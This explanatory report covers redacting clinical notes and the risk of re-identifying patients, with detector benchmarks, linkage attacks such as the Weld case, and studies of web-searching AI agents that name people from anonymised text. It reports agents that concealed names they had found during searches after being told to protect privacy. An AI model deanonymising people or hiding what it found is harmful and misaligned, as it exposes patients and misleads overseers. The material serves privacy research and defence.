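The fullest recent comparison of detectors, by Palacios and colleagues, used 100 notes from 96 patients of the hospital's cancer service. Three clinical annotators marked 5,322 spans of identifying text, about 53 per note; 72.1% were dates and 22.3% were names. The study compared eight language models, each given a prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories with examples, with two purpose-built programs and two simple pattern-based baselines. One of the programs, Stanford's TiDE, combines name recognition, patterns and a list of each patient's known identifiers. The other, OpenMed PII, is a model trained to find personal details.

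The table shows four of the language models and all the other systems. The last column shows the average number of missed spans per note, which is the share of spans missed times the 5,322 spans in the key, divided by 100 notes.

| System | Recall | Precision | Misses per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 2.1 |
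| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% | 3.7 |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% | 10.6 |
| Patterns plus a general name recogniser | 77.3% | 34.4% | 12.1 |
| TiDE, without its patient list | 75.9% | about 80% | 12.8 |
| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% | 22.7 |

Palacios and colleagues rank Sonnet 4.6 first because it had the highest F1 score (0.92). DeepSeek V3.2 caught more identifiers but made 2,264 mistaken deletions, compared with Sonnet's 679. Another language model, GPT-oss-20B, ran out of output space on some notes and caught fewer identifiers than TiDE.

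Sonnet's 96.0% recall means it missed 211 identifiers in 100 notes, or about two per note. At that rate, a clinic that sent 50 such notes a day would send out about 100 identifiers a day. Most would probably be dates, since dates are the most common identifiers in the key, and a leaked date is usually less serious than a leaked name. Overall recall counts the two equally, so a program that caught everything except names would still have a recall of about 78%.

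A hospital may care more about how many notes come out clean, with no marked identifiers left. If a program missed identifiers at random, a note with *n* identifiers would come out clean with probability *R*ⁿ, where *R* is recall. For DeepSeek, with a recall of 0.983 and 53 identifiers per note, that gives about 40%. About 60% of its notes were actually clean, partly because its misses clustered in certain notes. No model cleaned more than 65% of the notes. If misses were random, a program would need a recall of about 99.98% to clean 99% of notes with 53 identifiers.

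### Identifiers that only insiders recognise

Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital itself, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. A general instruction to remove Safe Harbor identifiers does not specify that "TCH" is a hospital and not a blood test. The falconer's note would have the same problem if staff wrote "LSC" for Larch Street Clinic.

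Palacios and colleagues then extended the prompt to name four categories: staff names beside their credentials, pager numbers, the names and abbreviations of institutions, and buildings. With this prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. Its overall recall, averaged over five runs, rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also deleted more clinical text. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 82.9% but lowered recall to 96.9%.

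These gains are probably overstated, since the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes. The method is still easy to copy, because a hospital can list its own abbreviations, buildings and telephone extensions in an afternoon. A small local program can also use much of that list.

The models also caught identifiers that the human annotators had overlooked. Across the notes, they removed 414 items that were not in the answer key, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be true PHI. The researchers then corrected the key for the 10 notes with the largest disagreements, which added 227 spans to the original 1,531.

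On those notes, Sonnet's recall with the original prompt fell from 97.2% against the old key to 84.7% against the corrected one, or about 27 misses per note. When the prompt named the local categories, recall was 98.0%. The corrected key covered only terms the models had found, which favours the models. The 10 notes were extreme cases, but the drop still means two misses per note is probably an underestimate.

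TiDE normally searches each note for a list of the patient's real identifiers, but the researchers switched this feature off so that every program saw only the note. They tested TiDE both ways on a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital. It caught 97.6% of identifiers without the list, the highest recall of any system on that set, and 97.1% with it.

The list therefore made little difference on those notes, although TiDE had little room to improve there. Part of TiDE's poor result on the cancer notes clearly had other causes, because a list of the patient's own details would not include staff pager numbers or building names. The 49 notes also contained mostly standard identifiers, and the models' lead in F1 shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. A hospital with simple notes may gain little by replacing a well-configured older program.

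### Other hospitals and other languages

Redaction programs often do worse on notes from a new institution. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 marked identifiers, chosen to cover a wide range of patients and document types. None of the four large language models they tested caught more than 66% of locations. They also trained a small model that a hospital can run itself. It caught 88% of all identifiers and 79% of hospital names in the Stanford notes, but only 39% of hospital names in an older public collection from another institution.

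One redaction tool scored 2% on hospital names in a set of radiology reports, but that score is a poor measure of how well it finds them because the "hospital" label there covered vendor names. Its detection of dates and telephone numbers transferred much better, since these look similar everywhere.

Burkin's results also varied with the type of note. The version of DeidSharp that favours recall caught 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes that Burkin had held out for testing, missing 10 of 889, with a precision of 54.3%. On 494 hospital discharge summaries it caught 95.3%, but these are much longer and contain far more identifiers, so it missed 1,371, or nearly three per summary.

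Ready-made tools did much worse on some of the notes. A model from Stanford and Penn caught 96.1% of identifiers in the nursing notes and 73.8% in the discharge summaries. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, caught 32.9% and 28.8%. Burkin ran these tools on their default settings but had tuned DeidSharp on other notes from the same collections, which gave it an advantage. All the notes came from one Boston hospital and had realistic substitutes for the original identifiers.

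Redaction models can miss more identifiers from other cultures, even in English notes, which leaves those patients less protected. Zambare and colleagues trained models on notes with typical American names, addresses and telephone numbers, then tested them with identifiers from other countries. Their BERT model's recall fell from 99% to between 75% and 83% on Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali identifiers. Llama-70B's recall stayed at 95% or above, but it deleted more ordinary text.

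More varied training examples largely fixed the problem. When the researchers trained BERT on identifiers from several countries, it caught at least 98% of the identifiers from each of the five language groups, even when they left that group out of training. But the test identifiers were synthetic, generated with Faker, so recall on real names may be lower.

Redaction is harder still in languages other than English. Ford and colleagues report that an early rule-based program with 97% recall on English notes reached at most 76% when researchers adapted it to another language. Maier and colleagues combined 13 detectors and found that their recall on news and other general text was 98.9% in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic. Recall for people's names varied less, at 99.1%, 93.2% and 87.8% respectively.

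A redaction program designed for one language can work well. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) built *Morpheus*, a program for Greek hospital documents that runs on an ordinary laptop. They tested it on 500 discharge notes that Google's Gemini had written about invented patients, using the names of real hospitals and towns. Two clinicians checked the 7,937 marked identifiers. Morpheus removed 98.5% of the direct identifiers, and no patient's own full name, date of birth or social security number remained in the notes.

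Its rate for quasi-identifiers was 93.4%, but Rorris and colleagues used that term for dates of care, clinicians' names, and the hospital's name and contact details. They did not ask Morpheus to remove diagnoses and counted it as an error when the program altered one. The 93.4% figure therefore does not cover details such as the falconer's rare disease and unusual occupation.

The software did worst on hospital names, removing 72.9% of them. At least one identifier or part of one remained in 210 of the 500 notes (42%), although 199 of the 271 remnants concerned the hospital and not the patient. Rorris and colleagues consider these hospital remnants harmless under Safe Harbor, while Palacios and colleagues hold that the rule covers them. Either way, an API provider that receives a batch of notes from a known customer can often guess the hospital.

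Morpheus also has a separate guard that scans the outgoing text for anything in the format of an identifier. It flagged only 2 of the 271 remnants, both telephone numbers, because a hospital's name has no distinctive format. A hospital should not treat such a guard as a second detector.

Morpheus uses realistic substitutes, which can hide its errors. When it mistook a drug or a condition named after a person for a patient's name, it replaced the term with an invented name and left no sign of the change.

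The percentages in these studies are not strictly comparable because the studies count misses differently. Burkin counts an identifier as caught if the program flags any part of it, while Posada and colleagues require the program to cover 80% of its characters. Rorris and colleagues count a miss if any whole word is left. A program that removed "Helen" and left "Tolliver" would succeed under Burkin's rule and fail under the other two. A hospital should therefore test a program on its own notes and have its own staff check what remains.

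### Redaction by an outside model

Several of the strongest detectors are hosted models. To have Claude Sonnet or Gemini remove a patient's name, the hospital must first send the name to the company that runs the model. Palacios and colleagues could send their notes because a business associate agreement covered them. Burkin notes that institutional policies and data use agreements often forbid this.

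Redaction does little if the same provider redacts the note and then answers the question, since that provider has already received the full text. It makes more sense when a provider with a BAA and zero data retention redacts the note and the hospital then sends the result to a second provider with weaker terms. This limits the number of firms that see the patient's name, but the hospital still has to trust the first provider with the full note.

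Posada and colleagues reduced this exposure but did not remove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google hosts, marked the identifiers in about 13,000 notes, and the researchers used the results to train a small model that could then run inside the hospital. The small model's average recall across the categories of identifier was 81%, against 90% for Gemini. A hospital could in principle run DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest recall on the Texas cancer notes, but that model has 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and needs far larger machines than most clinics own.

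A note does not meet Safe Harbor if the redaction software misses a name or full date. A hospital that sends such a note to a company without a BAA would be disclosing PHI. Expert Determination is more flexible because the expert can consider the software's measured miss rate. Without that determination, the hospital needs a BAA even for redacted text.

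## Matching a correctly redacted record to a person

A redaction program that caught every direct identifier in the falconer's note would still leave her age, sex, state, occupation and rare disease. Anyone who found the same details next to a name in another source could identify her. Researchers call this a linkage attack, and it uses details that Safe Harbor lets the hospital keep.

### The governor's hospital record

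The best-known linkage attack involved William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a college graduation on 18 May 1996. Newspapers named the hospital that admitted him and reported that he had a stress test and went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. The state's Group Insurance Commission later released the hospital records of state employees to researchers. It had deleted names and addresses but kept each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

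Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, suspected that birth date, sex and ZIP code together would identify most people. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she explains that 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of 78 years give 56,940 possible combinations, while an average five-digit ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents. She paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Weld's combination appeared once in the voter list and once in the hospital data, so she could match his name to his hospital record.

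The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later questioned how much the voter list had proved. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), he points out that it covered only about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code could have been the patient. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%.

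That figure is too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. About 35% of Cambridge adults were missing from the list. If the same share of 50-year-old men were missing, that left about 60 men, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday was about 85%. Barth-Jones makes a stronger point when he says that the attack hardly needed the voter list. The newspapers had already reported the hospital, the dates, the tests and the diagnosis, which was enough to find the record.

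The Weld case helped persuade HHS to restrict birth dates and ZIP codes in the Privacy Rule. Barth-Jones counts 7,299 other people who would have matched Weld on the details Safe Harbor allows.

### The 87% estimate

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 census to estimate how many Americans could be singled out as easily as Weld. It concluded that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code probably identified 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

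Sweeney's 87% is an upper bound because of how she counted. She split each ZIP code's residents into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 25 to 34 there are 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations, so if 7,300 or fewer people of that age lived in the ZIP code, she counted all of them as unique. But some of them would share a sex and birth date. If 7,000 people fall at random into 7,300 combinations, only about 38% will be alone in theirs. *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's AboutMyInfo project, now gives the estimate as "at most 87 percent".

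Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for shared birthdays and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, though the counting rule probably accounts for much of it. Many papers still quote the higher number, including the New York University study described below.

Either figure implies a high risk for a record that includes a full birth date, but the risk is much lower without one. Golle found that year of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code singled out 0.2% of people. The typical person under 50 shared those three details with about 200 others, or with about 3,000 if the record gave the county instead of the ZIP code.

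An attacker may be unable to find a person who is unique in a census. Sweeney's team tested this on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and health details. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 volunteers had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that the team matched 241 of them (42%) to names using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

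### Counting the people who fit

Let R be a register, meaning any list of named people that the attacker can search, such as a voter roll or a year of local newspapers. Let k be the number of people in R who fit every detail in the record. If the patient is in R and the attacker has no reason to prefer one candidate, a guess has probability 1/k of being right. For Weld, k was 1 in the voter list. Under Safe Harbor, k would have been about 7,300, and a guess would have been right about 0.01% of the time.

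For the falconer's note, the value of k depends on which of the remaining details the attacker can look up.

A record that gives only a patient's age, sex and state could match many people. Sweeney's census tables show 57,274 Vermont residents aged 45 to 54 in 1990, which is about 5,700 for each year of age, or about 2,900 women aged 52. The number is probably higher now because the state has grown, but 2,900 is close enough for this purpose. An attacker with only a list of residents and their ages would guess correctly about once in 2,900 tries.

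Adding the diagnosis probably reduces that group to the patient alone (k = 1). Acromegaly affects an estimated 3 to 14 people per 100,000, so we would expect about 0.09 to 0.4 other cases among the 2,900 women. The chance that no one else fits is therefore between 67% and 92%. The lower end of that probability range is more realistic, because the disease is more common in middle age than in childhood. The diagnosis only helps an attacker whose register includes diagnoses, such as someone inside a health insurer.

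Occupation is easier to look up. Falconers in the United States need a permit. Suppose that Vermont has 20 permit holders, four of them women, and that an attacker obtains the list. Sex and occupation alone then reduce k to 4, and an online search for the four women's ages would probably identify the patient. If a newspaper named the people hurt in the ferry collision, the attacker does not need the patient's disease or occupation.

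| What the attacker can search | Details matched | k | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of Vermont residents with age and sex | Age, sex, state | About 2,900 | 0.03% |
| Insurance claims for the whole state | Age, sex, state, acromegaly | Probably 1 | 100% if k is 1, 50% if k is 2 |
| A list of falconry permits (invented numbers) | Sex, occupation | 4 | 25% |
| A news report naming the injured | Age, sex, ferry collision | 1, if only one woman of 52 was hurt | Close to 100% |

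The note is the same in every row, so the hospital cannot calculate k from the note alone. It also has to consider which records a recipient could plausibly search, as in Expert Determination. Vaguer wording for the occupation and the accident would make the permit list and the news report much less useful for identifying the patient, but it would not reduce the risk from insurance claims. Later notes about the same patient add details that lower k further.

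The figures also assume that the register is complete. If the newspaper named only some of the injured, another 52-year-old woman might be the patient, just as an unregistered voter might have shared Weld's birthday. If the patient is missing from the register, every guess will be wrong.

A data set is k-anonymous when every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. Hospitals and statisticians can set a target for k and meet it by grouping ages into bands and replacing towns with counties. Barth-Jones objects that these changes can distort statistical relationships that researchers need. K-anonymity also suits tables better than notes, because a long note contains so many details that hardly any other note shares them all. Making a collection of notes k-anonymous would remove much of its clinical content.

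A larger k does not always protect the patient either. An employer who knows roughly when a worker went to hospital might find four records that fit. If all four list alcohol dependence, the employer learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is the worker's.

### Newspapers as a register

Sweeney tested whether newspaper stories could be used to identify patients in hospital data from Washington State. The state charged $50 for a file of its 648,384 hospitalisations in 2011. The file had no names, but it included each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, sex, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. States that collect such data do not have to follow HIPAA, and Washington's file was far more detailed than Safe Harbor allows.

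She searched a news archive for that year's stories containing the word "hospitalized" and found 81 people treated in the state whom she could try to match. Most had been in road accidents or assaults. A typical story gave a name, age, home town, hospital and date. Online public records supplied the person's birth date and ZIP code. A computer program then looked for hospital records that matched these details and the likely diagnosis codes, such as those for a motorcycle crash.

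The program found exactly one matching record for 35 of the 81 people (43%). Ten others matched two records, 11 matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A news reporter tried to check 14 of the unique matches by phone and reached eight people, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. The paper's summary overstates this check by describing all the matches as verified, but eight out of eight is still good evidence.

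The matched records often contained more than the newspapers had printed. Ten of the 35 included sensitive information such as venereal disease or drug or alcohol dependency, although most of those patients had come in after a vehicle accident. Sweeney also gave five difficult cases to a temporary office worker with no training in computing or medicine. The worker found all five correct records in two working days, mainly by searching the web for details missing from the first news story. Washington State has since limited the full file to applicants who pass a review.

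In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the test on hospital data from Maine and Vermont. In Maine, 69 of 244 names from news stories (28.3%) matched exactly one record, and in Vermont 16 of 47 did (34%). Some states had thought they were safer because their files did not give ages in months.

When the researchers then reduced both files to the Safe Harbor standard, the matches fell to eight in Maine, about 3% of the names, and five in Vermont, or 10.6%. Five is a small number for calculating a rate, but the matches show that year, age, sex, a broad area and a diagnosis can be enough to identify a patient when the attacker already knows about the accident. The falconer injured in a Vermont ferry collision is vulnerable to this kind of match.

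All these percentages cover only people whose names had already appeared in a newspaper. The 35 matches are about 0.005% of all records in the Washington file. Sweeney searched only four news sources and would have found more matches in a larger archive, but most patients never make the news. The risk from this attack is substantial for a patient whose accident was in the paper but tiny for an ordinary patient.

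### Field tests of Safe Harbor data

Critics of the re-identification literature rely heavily on a federal experiment from 2011. According to Barth-Jones, the office that coordinates US health information technology hired statisticians to try to re-identify about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system, all of which met Safe Harbor. The team used an expensive commercial database instead of a voter list, and the hospital system checked the suspected matches against the real names. Only two were correct, or 0.013% of the records. Even under very generous assumptions about what an attacker might know, the estimated risk stayed below 0.22%.

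Barth-Jones also cites a 2010 study by Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin, which estimated the share of each state's population that someone could identify in Safe Harbor data using a voter list. The share ranged from 0.01% to 0.25%, assuming a complete list. The cost of each successful match ranged from $0 to $17,000.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 published attacks, including some on other kinds of data. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%, and most of the studies were small. Only two of the 14 data sets had been de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those contained health data. The attack on that data set identified 0.013% of the records. El Emam and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to determine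 how well de-identification works.

The review's single reassuring result is the same federal experiment that Barth-Jones describes, so the two papers should not count as separate support. Sweeney objects that the team repeated the Weld attack, which matches basic demographic details, on data from which Safe Harbor had removed those details. The experiment therefore shows that Safe Harbor blocks the attack it was written to block, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who uses a news report. As Sweeney told Health Data Management in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, "The combination does not have to be demographics".

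Later work by her group supports that view. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017) used data from a study of pollution in Californian homes, redacted more heavily than the HIPAA standard requires, in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*. One team tried to identify the participants without knowing their names or addresses, and another scored the guesses without knowing the method. In one subset, the first team correctly identified about 25% of the records.

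That subset was a single housing development, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The attackers combined tax records with the study's location, pollutant measurements and descriptions of the homes. Searching such a small area was much easier than finding one person in a state. An API provider has a similar advantage when it can tell which clinic sent the notes.

### From tables to notes

Hospital databases have fixed columns, which makes matching straightforward. In a clinical note, the useful details are scattered through the text, and until recently a person generally had to read the note to use them. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) showed that small language models could do the matching automatically.

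The researchers used notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. One model turned each redacted note into an embedding, and a second did the same for each patient's profile, which included sex, birth date, address and record number. They trained the two models so that a note and the right profile had similar embeddings. For each new note, the system picked the closest profile from a database of several thousand patients. After the most effective redaction tool had masked everything it detected, which was more than 20% of the text, the system still picked the right patient for 9% of notes.

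The researchers designed this test to favour the attacker. They chose notes that contained as many of the profile details as possible, and the attacker already had every patient's profile and thousands of notes for training. The 9% also includes some redaction failures. In one example, the system found a patient from age, sex and city, but Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove the city. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers.

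### The New York University study

Jiang and colleagues published a larger test in February 2026, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They start from a causal diagram in which a patient's identity influences three kinds of information that feed into the note: sensitive details such as birth date and ZIP code, medical facts such as a diagnosis, and ordinary facts such as a hobby. Redaction cuts the link between the sensitive details and the note, but the medical and ordinary facts stay. A reader can use those facts to infer who the patient is, and from that the deleted details. They call these remaining routes "backdoor" paths.

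To measure how much information travels along them, the researchers redacted the notes with Philter and trained a version of BERT to predict six attributes: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the home area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They trained a separate model for each attribute on 80% of the patients and kept 10% for testing.

The models beat guessing on all six attributes, even after training on only 1,000 examples. They predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, while the month was the hardest to predict. For borough, the researchers also compared what a model could learn from different parts of the record. They used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 50 being guessing and 100 being perfect.

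| Text given to the model | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Redacted note | 78.35 |
| Full note with identifiers | 82.78 |

Jiang and colleagues infer that most of the risk comes from content that the law allows hospitals to share, since redaction lowered the model's score by only 4.43 points. The diagnosis result supports a modest version of this claim, because illness varies between neighbourhoods. The small gap between the redacted and full notes is harder to interpret. Many notes may never mention where the patient lives, which would leave redaction little to remove. Burkin's tests also showed that Philter misses some identifiers, and a leftover clinic name could reveal the borough, so part of the 78.35 may reflect imperfect redaction. A borough can have more than two million residents, so predicting it correctly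 is still far from identifying a patient.

The second stage of the study tried to do that. The attacker uses the six predictions to pull a group of matching patients from a database, then picks one at random. The chance of success is

P(reid) = P(group) × P(individual | group)

P(group) is the chance that the group contains the right patient. P(individual | group) is the chance of then picking that patient, which is again 1/k for a group of k people. If the group contained the patient 10% of the time and had 30 members, the chance of identifying the patient would be 0.10 × 1/30, or about 0.33%.

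An attacker can accept more than one answer for an attribute, such as either Brooklyn or Queens. That makes the group of matching people more likely to include the patient, but also larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every setting and found a highest risk of 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% that an attacker would achieve by always guessing the most common answers.

### How far the 0.34% reaches

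Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker holds the complete list of patients, with all six attributes for each. Few outsiders would have such a list. A voter list does not show when a person visited a hospital or how they paid, so the likeliest attackers are insiders, people with a stolen copy of the hospital's database, and companies that buy medical claims data. A model provider that received only the redacted notes would first need to obtain the patient list. Without it, the provider would face a much larger group of candidates and could not be sure that the patient was among them.

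The attack also needed a large set of notes with known answers for training, and these all came from one hospital system in New York City. The city's boroughs differ sharply in income and health, which may make location easier to predict there than in a more uniform place. Jiang and colleagues reasonably argue that the backdoor paths exist wherever hospitals redact notes, but the size of the risk could be quite different in a place like Vermont.

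Other features of the study make the estimate too low for a capable attacker. The model had 110 million parameters and used a 2018 design, so it was far weaker than current models, and better predictions could raise the risk considerably. Even perfect predictions could identify at most about a third of the roughly 17,000 patients, because the six attributes allow only 5,760 combinations. The study's attacker also chose at random within the group, whereas a real one could use the rest of the note to narrow it down.

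The paper's national estimate is much less convincing. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting such a risk would expose more than 800,000 people. But the chance of a correct guess depends on the length of the list. If the list is ten times as long, the groups of people who share the same six attributes are ten times as large, and each guess is a tenth as likely to be correct. The expected number of correct guesses in the test is about 58 among 17,000 patients, and a longer list would leave that number roughly unchanged. An attacker with a national list could do better by adding finer details of place, but the 800,000 figure would be right only if attackers had thousands of separate lists, each about as short as the study's and each containing the right patients.

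Press coverage made stronger claims than the paper. Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* called re-identification "trivial" and reported that AI had singled out a pregnant woman who enjoyed horse riding. She was an invented example used to explain the paper's diagram, and the attack the paper tested failed more than 99% of the time.

An average of 0.34% can also hide large differences between patients. The six attributes do not include occupation, hobbies or newsworthy accidents, and the attack did not match on diagnosis. A patient with asthma and an office job may face almost no risk, while the falconer could be easy to find. An attacker who can search newspapers and permit lists, such as an AI agent with web access, does not need to predict the falconer's income or insurance.

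## Web-searching agents and rewriting notes to resist them

In Sweeney's Washington State study, an office worker needed two working days to find the records of five patients. An AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own web searches and reads the results, can do similar work in minutes for a few dollars. Redacted notes have been fairly safe partly because tracing them to patients took so much labour. Few people would spend a day identifying an ordinary patient, but more might do so with an agent.

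Language models can also work from prose, whereas Sweeney's program matched ages, dates and diagnosis codes. They can infer facts that the text never states, which researchers call attribute inference. If the falconer's note left out her occupation but mentioned talon scratches on her forearm and an aviary behind her house, a model could infer that she keeps birds of prey, so deleting "falconer" would achieve little. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that extracted personal attributes from anonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

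### Naming people from anonymous text

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent with web access could identify people from anonymised text. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. Software summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles, but kept institutions, interests and demographic details. The agent then tried to name the person from the summary.

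The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches. Their software found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%.

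The software also identified people more often when they had written more. In a test on Reddit film forums, it had to match two sets of posts by the same user. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. By the same logic, a chart with twenty notes would expose a patient more than a single note would.

The Hacker News users had put their names on their profiles, so they may have been careless about what else they revealed. A closer parallel to redacted notes is a set of 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, which Anthropic partly redacted and published in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary commercial tools to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on 33 of the scientists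 and judged that it had named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. Neither study had a list of the interviewees' true identities, so the researchers checked the matches by hand.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had taken part in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so that they could check the agents' guesses against known identities. They removed names and other direct identifiers, and hid those Reddit sessions from the agents' search results. The five best set-ups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training, so cutting off web access would not prevent every identification.

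The models' confidence ratings made the attack more dangerous because an attacker could use them to discard the low-confidence guesses without checking each one. Across the six strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were right, but 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were right.

### From online profiles to clinical notes

None of these experiments used patients' notes, and the success rate on them would probably be lower. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test subjects were probably easier to find than most people. A Hacker News user may leave years of posts about a career that LinkedIn also describes. A clinical note is often only a page long, and most of its contents, such as blood pressure and drug doses, don't appear on any public website.

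Many patients also have no matching web page. When Wen and Li ran agents on all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), compared with 47% for the synthetic interviews, which described people who had chosen to be public.

Precision also falls when fewer of the patients can be found online. Suppose a thief runs the Hacker News agent on 1,000 redacted notes, and only 30 of the patients can be found. At the study's rates, the agent would name about 20 of those 30 correctly. It gave wrong names for about 7% of the Hacker News users, and if it did the same here, it would produce about 74 wrong names. Only about one name in five would be right, compared with nine in ten in the study.

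The thief could improve on this by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, on Reddit accounts, 90% of the matches their software reported could still be correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. However, it would then find only about 9% of the accounts that had one.

An attacker with a list of likely candidates does much better than one who starts with the open web. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent to identify who wrote 1,000 news articles. With web search, its list of 20 candidates included the true author in 1.2% of cases. With a prepared database of authors and their earlier work, the list included the true author in 78.1% of cases. Identifying a writer is a different problem from identifying a patient by details of their life, but the gap suggests that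 an insider with a patient list is still a greater danger than an outsider with a search engine.

The evidence on formal documents is mixed. Lermen and colleagues describe a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court rulings. They also describe a study of medical records and chatbot conversations in which an attacker with background information could still infer sensitive facts after commercial redaction. The attack begins by extracting identifying details from the text, which can be done without any web page about the patient. *PrivMeSA* (2026) uses a language model for this step on messages about emergency visits, then matches the details to a register of 205,504 patients.

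The 67% success rate therefore does not apply to patients in general, but an agent could still find a patient as distinctive as the falconer. At the study's prices, someone holding 10,000 stolen notes could run an agent on all of them for $10,000 to $40,000 and keep only the high-confidence answers.

Safeguards in the models are a weak defence. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect privacy, the share of people the models named fell from 75.1% to 21.6% on the transcripts tested. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had found it during its searches. If a hospital's own assistant can search the web, it may put a patient's details in its search queries even when its answer omits them.

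### Rewriting instead of deleting

Agents use context to identify people, so a defence has to change the context as well as the names. Wen and Li tested masking on a sample of interviews whose speakers models could already identify. After names and similar items were masked, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of cases.

A rewriting program can make a detail vaguer, replace it with a different one, or change the events around it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, a May preprint by Li, Wen and Li (2026), compares several ways of doing this. They rewrote 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents had already linked to a person or a small group. They then gave the rewritten versions to three models with web search and counted how many speakers each model could still identify.

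The AURA system first uses a model with web search to find which details in an interview could identify the speaker. It rewrites the text repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details, and marks every passage that changed. It then drafts several replacements for the marked passages only, and chooses the version that reveals the least. If two versions are equally safe, it prefers the one that keeps more of the meaning.

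To measure how much information remained after rewriting, the researchers listed 4,758 pairs of facts, each joining one about the speaker's background to one from the interview's content. They then tested how many pairs another model could recover from the rewritten text.

| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's redaction software | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
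| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest counts among the three attacking models. Asking a model once to anonymise a text, as a busy clinician might, left at least 11 speakers identifiable. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve.

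AURA's advantage came mainly from choosing the details separately for each interview. When the researchers limited it to eight fixed attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth, the models identified 3 to 14 speakers. Like Safe Harbor's list, any fixed list is unlikely to include unusual details such as a ferry collision.

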